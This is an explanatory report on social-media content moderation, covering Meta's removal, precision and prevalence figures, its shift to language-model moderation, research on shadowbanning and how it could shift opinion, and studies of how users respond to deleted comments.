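Meta's removals fell sharply. Particle.news' *Meta's Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* gives a total of about 1.6 billion for the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Mistakes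 probably fell both because Meta removed less and because it switched off its least accurate systems, which should have made the remaining removals more accurate. These two effects can't be separated using the totals.

### Fifty-three million false positives

Precision is a better test than the number of mistakes because it does not automatically improve when a platform removes less. Meta first published worldwide precision figures for the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for that quarter. Together, that is about 53 million wrongful removals in three months, or roughly 570,000 a day.

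A figure of 570,000 wrongful removals a day is hard to reconcile with a 90% reduction since January, which would imply about 5.7 million a day beforehand. At an error rate of one or two in ten, Meta would have been removing some 29 to 57 million posts a day, but in December 2024 it described its daily removals as "millions". The figures probably cover different kinds of enforcement. For example, the December estimate excluded spam attacks, while the later count seems to include spam.

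Mistakes rose again in the fourth quarter of 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta otherwise described its error rate as stable. A quarterly average can hide such an episode. If false positives doubled for one week out of 13, the total for the quarter would rise by only about 8%.

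The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), show that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong. Facebook's figure was close to the one for the third quarter of 2025, while Instagram's had risen from about 87%.

### How much abuse stayed up

Precision can rise while more abuse stays online. This happens in the invented example with a million comments when the site returns to the high threshold. To detect this, a platform needs to measure the abuse its systems miss.

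Meta measures *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to posts that break a rule. It estimates this share by having people label a sample of content. A prevalence of 0.08% means that eight of every 10,000 views went to posts that broke a rule.

The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. Prevalence was still lower than the 0.08–0.09% that Bickert (2022) reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*, when enforcement was stricter.

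Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased much more:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better training and new procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
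| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, but not all of the increase can be attributed to looser moderation. The largest jump coincided with changes in how reviewers label the samples, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes. If reviewers become better at recognising violations, measured prevalence rises even if users see the same posts as before. This had already happened in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

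The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from the second quarter of 2025. Meta wrote that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook had risen because of its changes to reduce mistakes, and that it had taken further measures to limit the increase. The trade-off seems not to be rigid, since prevalence fell in the fourth quarter while the error rate stayed about the same, apart from the bug.

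Meta's summaries for 2025 and early 2026 do not list hateful content among the exceptions to generally stable prevalence, even though removals for hateful conduct had fallen by more than half. But changes in hateful content are harder to track because Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. As SMEX pointed out, this changes what Meta counts. A post that broke the rules in 2024 but was permitted in 2025 no longer adds to prevalence, whatever its effect on the people it attacks.

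The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and the six months after the policy change. KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds* reports that abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats among them from 1,800 to 7,600. Hateful comments rose from 6,900 to 30,000, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. The increase affected both parties, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

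CCDH had no comparison group, and the policy change coincided with a change of government, which may have made people angrier at Congress. Even so, a fourfold increase in threats is large, and Meta had said in advance that its filters would catch less.

The study doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's figures. Abusive comments made up little more than 1% of the comments CCDH analysed, and members of Congress are a tiny part of Facebook. Prevalence also counts views, so a threat that only its target and a few others read barely affects it. A death threat and a crude joke with the same number of views count equally toward the total of violating views, although their effects on someone deciding whether to keep posting are very different.

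### What Meta's samples can show

Meta's sampling method can detect changes in the overall accuracy of its removals if the company labels the samples consistently. According to Meta, two people may review the same post, with a third to settle disagreements, and the company calculates a 95% confidence range to account for chance differences between samples. The range does not account for errors that reviewers share, such as when both misread a dialect in the same way and agree on the wrong label.

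The overall figure can also hide poor accuracy in a small category. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that each quarter the company acts on hundreds of millions of Facebook posts for spam, but on fewer than ten million for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and five million incitement posts with 70% precision, overall precision would be about 94.6%, even though 30% of the incitement removals would be wrong. A post about a political protest is much more likely to be classed as incitement than as spam.

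Meta avoids this problem when it counts false positives. It estimates precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals, and adds up the results. In the example, this gives 15 million wrongful removals for spam and 1.5 million for incitement. But if a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of a broader one. Averaging could therefore hide errors concentrated in a small language or an unusual type of post.

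A flawed rule can also make a mistaken removal count as correct. If the Al-Shifa video had clearly shown internal organs, a reviewer following the letter of the rule would have marked its removal correct, although Meta and the Board agreed that the video should stay up. The published definitions also do not cover every restriction. Meta's false-positive count includes only wrongful removals, so it would exclude the demotion the Board objected to. Its precision figure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

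Prevalence includes some of the abuse that precision leaves out, but only the violations that reviewers recognise. Meta would also have to label its samples by type of content to find out how many of the 53 million false positives were complaints, warnings or political criticism.

### Newer AI systems

A more accurate classifier can reduce false positives and missed abuse at the same time. Meta has been testing large language models for this purpose since at least early 2025, when it reported that they outperformed human reviewers in some policy areas. It also used them to take posts that were very likely harmless out of the review queue, which left reviewers more time for the rest.

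Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a wider move to these models, which the company announced in March 2026. Meta said it would deploy only models that had consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. In one early test, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Lowering a threshold could not have achieved both by itself. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credited to language models.

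The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, and Meta says they understand slang and context better. This could help with problems like those of 2023. But the results Meta gave in March concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. They are weak evidence that the systems can tell a furious complaint from harassment, which is a different task.

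*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company aimed to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes the target more narrowly, as over 90% of the review workload for specific content formats. Both articles rely on a Financial Times report, and both describe the share of work rather than the share of staff.

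Meta has also started using AI to help measure prevalence. This may allow it to label far more posts, but it makes comparisons with earlier years harder. If similar models enforce the rules and label the samples, both may miss the same insults, and posts removed by mistake may be counted as correct removals.

Appeals carry the same risk. Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to more AI. These statements could both be true if many users never reach the final stage. For those users, software would confirm a decision made by software, much as it did for the person who posted the Al-Shifa video.

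## Shadowbanning and its effect on opinion

When a platform removes a post, the author usually gets a notice or at least finds the post missing. A shadowbanned author, whose posts the platform secretly hides or demotes, gets no notice and still sees them in their usual place. In 2019, a Reddit user discovered that nobody else had been able to read his comments for a year. Reddit had banned him by accident and restored the comments after he contacted support.

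### What the word covers

Shadowbanning used to have a narrower meaning. In *Content Moderation with Shadowbanning*, Hojati and Nault quote a 2006 description by Michael Pryor, co-founder of Fog Creek Software. The company's software hid a troublemaker's posts from everyone else, so the troublemaker got no replies and would "eventually just go away".

People now also use the word for milder restrictions that the platform does not announce. The main forms are:

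- hidden replies, which other users cannot see at all or see only after clicking "show more replies"
- search exclusion, which keeps an account out of search results or out of the suggestions that appear as someone types
- demotion in feeds and recommendations

The two meanings allow a platform to deny shadowbanning while doing some of these things. In 2018, reporters found that several prominent Republicans no longer appeared in Twitter's search suggestions. Twitter replied that it did not shadowban, since anyone who visited the accounts could still see their tweets. That was a fair answer under the old meaning but not the new one. Instagram, TikTok and Facebook have also denied the practice or distanced themselves from it, according to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*. Twitter, by then called X, began to acknowledge it in its terms of service in 2024, according to *Revealing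 The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024).

Low visibility alone does not prove a shadowban, because most posts get little attention for ordinary reasons. *The democratic perils of hidden moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) therefore defines hidden moderation as limiting a post's spread because the platform considers the post undesirable, in breach of its rules, or close to breaching them. Outsiders can rarely observe that reason, even when they can see that a post's spread is limited.

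### Why platforms keep it secret

Secrecy is useful against spammers. A spammer who learns that a filter has caught a message can change the wording and try again, while one who still sees the message online has no reason to. Secrecy also makes it harder to work out how the detection system operates.

Other reasons apply to ordinary users too. Hojati and Nault point out that a platform has to satisfy authors, readers, advertisers and governments, who want different things. Demotion lets the platform reassure advertisers without openly censoring authors. Demotion also requires no published rule and leads to fewer complaints and appeals. It may also leave users' behaviour unchanged. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports this result from two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network.

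Shadowbanning can reduce appeals without reducing mistakes, because users may not know that their posts are hidden. A customer who knows that a site has removed her warning about a charger can appeal, rewrite it or post it elsewhere. If the site hides it without telling her, she may think that nobody cared. People who earn money from their posts can also lose sponsors without knowing why.

Errors can also spread from one account to another. Hojati and Nault cite a 2019 report that Twitter had hidden some accounts only because they were associated with shadowbanned accounts.

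### Counting shadowbans from outside

An outsider can test directly for some forms of shadowbanning. For example, a program can search for an account's exact name and record whether the account appears.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020 for three restrictions: missing from search suggestions, missing from search results, and "ghost bans", in which Twitter replaced a user's tweets with a message that they were unavailable. They started from four groups of accounts and worked outwards through the accounts these interacted with. They found at least one restriction on 2.34% of the profiles around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament. Exclusion from search suggestions was about 11 times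 as common as ghost bans.

Twitter had blamed bugs for some earlier restrictions, so Le Merrer and colleagues tested whether a random bug could explain the pattern. If a bug had a 2.34% chance of restricting each user, a network of 703 people should contain about 16 restricted accounts, but one such network contained about 319. Users with a restricted contact were also nearly four times as likely as the average user to be restricted.

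These clusters rule out a bug that affects users at random, but not one that affects users with something in common. For example, Twitter's software could have produced such clusters if it treated the contacts of a restricted account as suspicious. An abusive user's contacts include people who argue with them, so such a rule could restrict the user's critics as well as their friends.

In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) audited about 25,000 American Twitter accounts several times in 2020 and 2021. Shadowbans were rare, and more common among accounts that behaved like bots than among verified or older accounts. Twitter was more likely to demote replies from users who used offensive language or posted about politics, whether from the left or the right. This matters for criticism because people often criticise a company or politician by replying to them. But the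 effects of content on shadowbans changed over time. A later summary by some of the same researchers, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, lists #Pride and #BLM among the hashtags that triggered bans in 2020 but not in 2021.

*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), a conference abstract covering 41,092 accounts, reports that 6.2% of them had been shadowbanned at least once.

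The 6.2% rate is more than twice the highest rate Le Merrer and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Le Merrer and colleagues checked accounts at one point in time, while Jaidka and colleagues checked six times over a year and counted an account if any check found a restriction. If the bans at each check were independent of earlier ones, a rate of 1.1% per check would produce 6.2% over six checks. If Twitter always restricted the same accounts, the rate per check would be 6.2%. Jaidka and colleagues also counted demoted replies, which the earlier audit did not test for, and their sample was entirely American.

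The tests in both audits could not detect some restrictions, including demotion in users' feeds. To address this problem, Galeazzi and colleagues used view counts, which Twitter made public in 2022. They divided each post's views by its author's follower count so that they could compare large and small accounts. One of their datasets covered tweets about military aid to Ukraine, and the other covered the 2024 US election.

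Posts with links to other websites got about an eighth as many views per follower as posts without links in the Ukraine data, and about a quarter as many in the election data. For an author with 1,000 followers, a typical Ukraine post would get 246 views without a link and 33 with a link to a news site.

The penalty applied to reliable and unreliable sources alike. The political sides had similar visibility overall. In the election data, for example, the typical Trump supporter got 0.049 views per follower and the typical opponent got 0.048. Some individual accounts differed much more. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, got about 12 times as many views per follower as the Russian state outlet RT, although readers shared the two outlets' posts at similar rates.

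Galeazzi and colleagues consider algorithmic intervention the most likely explanation for these gaps, but they could not prove it because they had no access to the algorithm. If readers reply to links less often, a feed that favours posts with many replies might show fewer links even without a rule against them. Automated accounts posted many of the links, which could also account for part of the gap. RT's low figure could reflect legal blocks in some countries as well as demotion by X. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examines where comparisons of view counts fail as proof, which matters because many users rely on such comparisons to judge whether they have been shadowbanned.

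A platform might demote links just to keep people on the site. This would not count as hidden moderation under the definition above, but it could still reduce the reach of criticism that links to evidence. For example, a warning about a charger may reach fewer people if it links to the official recall notice.

### What the platform gains

Audits cannot show whether platforms profit from shadowbanning. Hojati and Nault study this question with an economic model that compares it with open removal.

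Users in the model differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale *x* from 0 to 1. A user gets a benefit of α*x* from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most, and a fixed benefit *v* from reading. But every post more extreme than the user's own causes discomfort. Without moderation, a user's total benefit is

α*x* + *v* − (1 − *x*²)/2,

where the last term adds up the discomfort. Anyone whose total is below zero stays away. The platform earns advertising money for each user who takes part.

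With open removal, the platform deletes all posts above a threshold *y*. This lowers the remaining users' discomfort from (1 − *x*²)/2 to (*y*² − *x*²)/2. Users above the threshold can't post, and being moderated lowers their utility by *c*, which is more than they gain from reading, so they leave.

With shadowbanning, the platform hides the same kind of posts, but users don't know whether it does so. They believe that it does with probability θ. A user above the threshold therefore expects

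(1 − θ) × (benefit without moderation) + θ × (*v* − *c*).

If θ is low enough, many extreme users stay, because they think that people are probably reading their posts.

The table applies the model to values that Hojati and Nault use in an illustration (*v* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3, α = 0.3), with users who think shadowbanning is as likely as not (θ = 0.5). The platform chooses the threshold that attracts the most users.

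| Policy | Posts hidden or removed | Who takes part | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | None | 0.53 to 1 | 47% |
| Open removal | Above 0.63 | 0 to 0.63 | 63% |
| Shadowbanning | Above 0.33 | 0 to 0.33, and 0.64 to 1 | 68% |

Without moderation, the mildest users stay away. Open removal brings them in but drives out the extreme ones. Shadowbanning attracts users at both ends of the scale and earns the platform the most. It is also much stricter, since the platform hides everything above 0.33. Just over half of participants write posts that nobody else sees.

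The advantage depends on users not being too suspicious. In this example, if users think the probability of shadowbanning is above 83%, all the extreme users leave and the platform earns no more than it would from open removal. The platform therefore has no reason to tell users that it shadowbans. In an article from the Haskayne School of Business (2025), Hojati compared mandatory disclosure to "requiring magicians to explain their tricks while performing them", but also argued that platforms should not shadowban political speech.

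#### When users benefit

Hojati and Nault measure users' gains by *consumer surplus*, the sum of the benefits that participating users expect. Consumer surplus can be higher with shadowbanning than with open removal when users are moderately suspicious and care more about reading than about posting, but it is never higher than with no moderation. In the example above, it is about 46% lower with shadowbanning than with open removal.

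*Social welfare* is consumer surplus plus the platform's profit. Hojati and Nault find that shadowbanning raises social welfare when users are moderately suspicious. Users are worse off than with no moderation, but the platform gains more than they lose.

These benefits depend on the assumption that all users are equally suspicious. If suspicion instead increases with the extremeness of a user's own posts, shadowbanning never produces higher consumer surplus or social welfare than the alternatives. The second assumption seems more realistic, since people who have had trouble with moderators before have more reason to expect it again. In a two-period version of the model, users become more suspicious after the platform hides their posts, so the platform may avoid shadowbanning even if suspicion was low at first.

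The model also allows for detection errors. A platform will shadowban only if its detection technology is accurate enough, but it doesn't always want perfect accuracy. If being moderated harms users a lot, the extreme users that better detection drives away can outnumber the moderate users it attracts.

The measure of consumer surplus favors shadowbanning because it counts the benefit users expect from posting rather than the benefit they receive. If θ is 0.5, someone whose posts nobody can see still adds half of the usual benefit of posting to the total. The model also treats posts that are more extreme than the reader's own only as a source of discomfort. A warning about a dangerous product can be unpleasant to read and still be useful, so the results do not show whether hiding legitimate criticism improves welfare.

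### When readers cannot trust silence

Secrecy also affects readers, who draw conclusions from what they don't see. Imagine that 10% of charger models are dangerous. On an unmoderated site, a dangerous model has a visible warning 80% of the time and a safe one never does. If a buyer finds no warning, the chance that the charger is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If the site secretly hides half of the warnings, a dangerous charger model has no visible warning 60% of the time, and the chance that a model with no visible warning is dangerous rises to about 6%. A buyer who doesn't know about the hiding will still think it is 2%. A buyer who wrongly suspects a site of hiding warnings will overestimate the risk and avoid safe chargers.

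Kominers and Shapiro analyse this kind of problem in general terms in *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies*. A sender gives information to a receiver, who acts on it, and a moderator can block some of that information. If the receiver knows the moderator's policy, blocking false or harmful messages can improve the result. If the policy is secret, the receiver may not trust the moderator. The moderator can then guarantee an improvement only by blocking information that makes a harmful act possible, such as instructions for a weapon. Blocking messages because they encourage false beliefs can backfire.

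Their newer version, *Robust Content Moderation* (2026), also considers moderators who flag or alter messages. A moderator cannot control how people react to what they see, so removing information is still the only reliable way to change the outcome. This supports hiding some dangerous material but gives little support for secretly hiding opinions that a platform considers mistaken.

### How hidden posts can shift opinion

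Chen and Zaman (2024) ask in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* how far a platform could move its users' opinions by choosing which posts to hide. Their method works separately on each link between an author and a follower, so one follower can see a post that is hidden from another.

Each user *i* has an opinion θ_i between 0 and 1. (Chen and Zaman use θ for opinions, while Hojati and Nault use it for suspicion.) User *j* posts λ_ji times a day to follower *i*. The platform chooses a ban strength u_ji for each link, where 0 means that the follower sees everything and 1 means that the follower sees nothing. The opinion of user *i* then changes at the rate

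dθ_i/dt = Σ_j λ_ji × (1 − u_ji) × f(θ_j − θ_i),

where the sum covers everyone whom user *i* follows. A ban strength of 0.5 hides half of the posts on a link and so halves their influence.

The function *f* describes how much a single post persuades its reader. Chen and Zaman use a *bounded-confidence* rule:

f(x) = ωx if |x| ≤ ε, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

People move slightly towards opinions close to their own and ignore those further away. In the main simulations, a post moves a follower's opinion by a fraction ω = 0.003 of the gap between the follower's opinion and the author's, provided the gap is smaller than ε = 0.1. If the follower's opinion is 0.50 and the author's is 0.55, the post moves the follower by 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015. If the author's opinion is 0.70, the post has no effect because the gap is 0.20.

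#### The daily calculation

The platform first chooses a goal *r*, such as the average opinion of its users. It then calculates how much the posts on each link help or hurt that goal:

B_ji = (∂r/∂θ_i) × λ_ji × f(θ_j − θ_i).

The first factor is how much the goal changes when the follower's opinion changes slightly. If the goal is the average opinion of *n* users, this factor is 1/*n* for everyone. The other two factors give the change in the follower's opinion per day. Links that lower the average have a negative B_ji.

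Each day, the platform chooses the ban strengths that maximise

Σ B_ji × (1 − u_ji),

subject to a cap on the average ban strength across all links and a limit on the strength for any single link. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software can solve even for very large networks. If the platform can block links completely, the solution is simple. It hides the links that hurt the goal most until it reaches the cap or runs out of harmful links. The next day, opinions have changed slightly and it calculates again.

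The method is greedy, meaning it optimizes each day's gain without planning ahead. Planning for the whole year might achieve more, but it would take too much computation for a real social network.

#### An example with three users

Suppose three users, A, B and C, have opinions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 about whether a charger is safe, where 1 means complete trust. A and B follow each other, and so do B and C. Each user posts once a day.

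Without shadowbanning, four small changes happen each day:

- A's posts lower B's opinion by 0.00015.
- B's posts lower C's opinion by 0.00015.
- B's posts raise A's opinion by 0.00015.
- C's posts raise B's opinion by 0.00015.

These changes cancel out, so the average stays at 0.50. A platform that wants to raise the average hides A's posts from B and B's posts from C. A and B now each rise by 0.00015 a day while C stays the same, so the average rises by 0.0001 a day.

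At a constant rate, the average would rise by 0.0365 in a year. The daily gain shrinks as the opinions get closer, so the actual increase is about 0.027. The average can never exceed 0.55, because shadowbanning removes posts without adding any, so it cannot push people beyond the highest opinion already in the network.

Nobody in the example posted anything false or abusive. The platform stopped doubts from reaching people who were more trusting, but let those people's reassurance reach the doubters. If A's doubts were justified, B became more confident in a dangerous charger.

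### One year on two simulated networks

Chen and Zaman tested the method on Twitter data about the 2016 US presidential election and about the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests), a French protest movement. An opinion of 1 meant strong support for Trump in the election data and for the protesters in the Gilets Jaunes data. They took 30,000 users from each dataset, half with opinions above 0.5 and half with opinions of 0.5 or below. The election network had about 840,000 links and the Gilets Jaunes network had about 1.1 million.

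The simulated platform updated its bans every day for a year, with the average ban strength capped at 5%. It pursued three goals in separate runs. The table compares the results with those for the same network without shadowbanning. Variance measures how widely opinions are spread around the average.

| Goal | US election | Gilets Jaunes |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average opinion | 9% higher | 12% higher |
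| Reduce the variance | 7% lower | 23% lower |
| Increase the variance | 40% higher | 60% higher |

The percentages for the average and the variance are not comparable. If the average would otherwise have been 0.50, a 9% increase would take it to 0.545. A 60% increase in variance means the standard deviation, the more familiar measure of spread, is about 26% higher.

The platform needed less shadowbanning to bring opinions together than to push them apart. In the model, people move towards opinions near their own, which helps the platform reduce variance. In the election network, it could gradually stop banning altogether when reducing variance, but had to keep banning at full strength to raise the average opinion or increase the variance.

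A small number of links accounted for most of the effect, and raising the cap above about 10% brought no further gain. But if the platform could hide no more than half of the posts on any one link, shadowbanning had very little effect. In this model, hiding particular people from particular followers can change opinion considerably, while mild demotion of many accounts barely changes it.

The simulation shows what such a policy could achieve if people responded to posts as the model assumes. It does not show that any platform has tried this or that it would work on real users. The simulated platform is given everyone's opinion and chooses its bans with the same equation that calculates their effects. A real platform would have to estimate people's opinions and how they respond to posts, and it would make mistakes.

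The equation also leaves out most of what affects opinion. In the model, users never watch the news, talk to people offline, stop following someone, or notice that a friend has gone quiet. The hundredth post on a subject persuades them as much as the first. Chen and Zaman chose a low shift rate, below what experiments on persuasion imply, because people scroll past many posts. They also tried several other values for ω and ε, and shadowbanning always helped the platform achieve its goal. But every version assumes that nearby opinions attract each other, so the tests don't cover posts that irritate readers and push them away.

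The 5% cap is less cautious than it looks. Chen and Zaman based it partly on the finding that Twitter had shadowbanned 6.2% of accounts at least once in a year, but their cap allows a platform to completely hide 5% of all links every day and to choose them for their effect on opinion. The two audits of Twitter found accounts missing from search and replies hidden from everyone, but neither tested for bans on particular pairs of users.

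### A biased policy that looks neutral

In Chen and Zaman's simulations, a platform could shadowban the side it favoured more often than the other, so comparing the two rates would have given the wrong impression of its political bias. They counted a user as shadowbanned if at least one follower could not see all of the user's posts. When the platform tried to move opinion towards Trump, it initially shadowbanned Republicans slightly more often than Democrats. When it tried to increase support for the Gilets Jaunes, it shadowbanned supporters nearly three times as often as opponents.

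A count of shadowbanned users can show heavy moderation of both sides even when all of it pushes opinion in the same direction. Consider a longer line of 11 users with opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each follows their immediate neighbours, and ε is just above 0.1, so neighbours influence each other. To raise the average opinion, the platform hides each user's posts from the neighbour with the higher opinion. This shadowbans all six users at or below 0.5 and four of the five above it (all but the user at 1), although every hidden post would have pulled a neighbour's opinion down.

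The bounded-confidence rule makes the pattern harder to recognise. In the main simulations, people whose opinions differ by more than 0.1 have no influence on each other, so the platform gains nothing by hiding a movement's opponents from its committed supporters. Instead, it hides people with slight doubts from others who are a little more enthusiastic, which means many of the silenced critics are on the side the platform wants to help.

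Chen and Zaman propose checking the links between users rather than individual users. An auditor would check which way each hidden post would have moved the follower's opinion, and whether most of the hidden posts would have moved opinions in the same direction. This requires a record of whose posts were hidden from whom, and estimates of both people's opinions. None of the Twitter audits had such records. European law now requires platforms to tell users when their posts are demoted, but individual notices would not reveal a pattern across posts.

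The Blog of the APA argues that shadowbanning makes it harder for citizens to judge whether all political speakers get a fair chance to be heard, even if it does not wrong individual users. The simulations suggest that publishing the number of shadowbans for each party would not be enough to show whether they do. A platform could report equal numbers and still be hiding mainly the posts that might have shifted opinion in one direction.

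## How users respond to being moderated

Moderation affects authors, bystanders and readers in different ways. Authors lose a post or its audience. Bystanders, who take part in the same discussion or community, may change what they write because a comment is missing or because they fear the same treatment. Readers just see a different selection of posts. Studies can reach opposite conclusions because they measured different groups.

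### Deleted comments on Facebook

People who write threats differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups cannot show how deleting a threat affects its author. A randomised experiment could, but it would mean deliberately leaving some threats online. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used Facebook's thresholds instead.

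In the summer of 2022, a Facebook classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are almost the same, and so, on average, are the people who wrote them. If those people's later behaviour differs sharply at the threshold, deletion is the likely cause. Comparing people on either side of a threshold in this way is called a *regression discontinuity design*.

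The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook sometimes deleted lower-scoring comments after a user reported them, and other systems spared some higher-scoring ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore calculated

effect of deletion = (jump in later behaviour) / (jump in the chance of deletion),

with both jumps measured at the threshold. Suppose that crossing it raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60%, and that authors just above it break the rules 0.05 fewer times in the following week. The effect of a deletion is then 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

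The data covered 412 million comments by American adults. The table shows the effect of a deletion on authors with no recent violations.

| Days after deletion | Change in posts and comments | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 | −0.117 |
| 14 | −5.72 | −0.144 |
| 21 | −3.95 (not significant) | −0.196 |
| 28 | −1.99 (not significant) | −0.192 |

Authors just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of them. Compared with these averages, deletion reduced commenting by about a third and violations by about half. Violations fell partly because people wrote less, but the share of comments that Facebook hid or deleted also fell, from about 1.8% to 1.3%.

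After four weeks, users whose comments were deleted still had fewer violations, but there was no longer a clear difference in how much they wrote. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The 28-day estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: ten fewer comments to six more), so some lasting withdrawal is possible. Still, the result suggests that Tessa and colleagues were too pessimistic in treating the loss of activity after a removal as permanent in their simulation.

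The violation count is limited because it comes from Facebook's own enforcement. A user who learned to phrase threats so that the classifier misses them would appear to have reformed. So would someone whose harmless comment was wrongly deleted and who then avoided angry but permitted language. The study did not separate correct deletions from wrongful ones.

#### Effects on the rest of the thread

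Deleting a comment also changed how other people behaved, at least in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time. These threads normally received about 28 more comments, including 1.5 violations. After a deletion, they received 13 fewer comments and 0.95 fewer violations. People other than the author of the deleted comment accounted for 7.4 of the 13 fewer comments and 0.88 of the 0.95 fewer violations.

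Facebook left no sign of the deleted comment, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation. More probably, people had nothing to react to and the argument never started. The comments that people never posted may include replies that would have challenged the threat. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no clear effect in longer threads, perhaps because fewer people would have seen any one comment.

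#### Hiding without a warning

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author or on the thread. Authors received no warning when Facebook hid their comments, which may explain why they carried on as before. But Facebook also set a lower threshold for hiding comments than for deleting them, so the hidden comments were probably milder, and hiding worse ones might have a larger effect.

Facebook normally hid comments that fell just short of deletion, so the study compared deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment fully visible. If hiding has an effect of its own, the total effect of deletion is larger than these figures.

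### Removal and review by volunteers

Volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined whether removal improved the behaviour of the users who had posted the comments. A before-and-after comparison could mislead, since someone who writes a hostile comment in a heated argument may calm down without intervention.

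Moderators often took hours to remove a comment, and some authors kept posting in the meantime. Srinivasan and colleagues used this delay to compare rule-breakers whose comments had been removed with those whose comments had not yet been removed. Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards. They found no evidence that it made authors less toxic, more persuasive or more engaged. These results apply only to unusually active users, because others did not post during the delay.

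Some language editions of Wikipedia have a stricter policy and hold back edits by new or unregistered users until a trusted editor approves them. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 of these editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits out of sight. It may have discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most. The study found little support for opponents' worry that newcomers will lose interest if their work doesn't appear at once, or for supporters' hope that people will write more carefully if they expect a review.

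Wikipedia discloses how its system works and shows the status of each edit. People may tolerate a known delay more easily than unexplained silence, so the result doesn't show that secretly holding back comments would be equally harmless. Correcting an encyclopedia article also carries less social risk than complaining about a company or a politician.

#### Bots and human moderators

The moderator's identity may affect whether people keep posting. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. It gave each user a "self-censorship" score between 0 and 1, based on how much less the user posted afterwards. A user whose posting fell to about a sixth of its earlier level scored 0.5. A user who posted as much as before still scored about 0.065, so a score that low is not evidence of self-censorship.

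The average score was 0.081 after removals for bad formatting and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Compared with removals by bots, scores were 0.072 higher after removals by individual moderators and 0.085 higher after removals by shared "mod team" accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, and that a team account leaves them with no specific person to appeal to.

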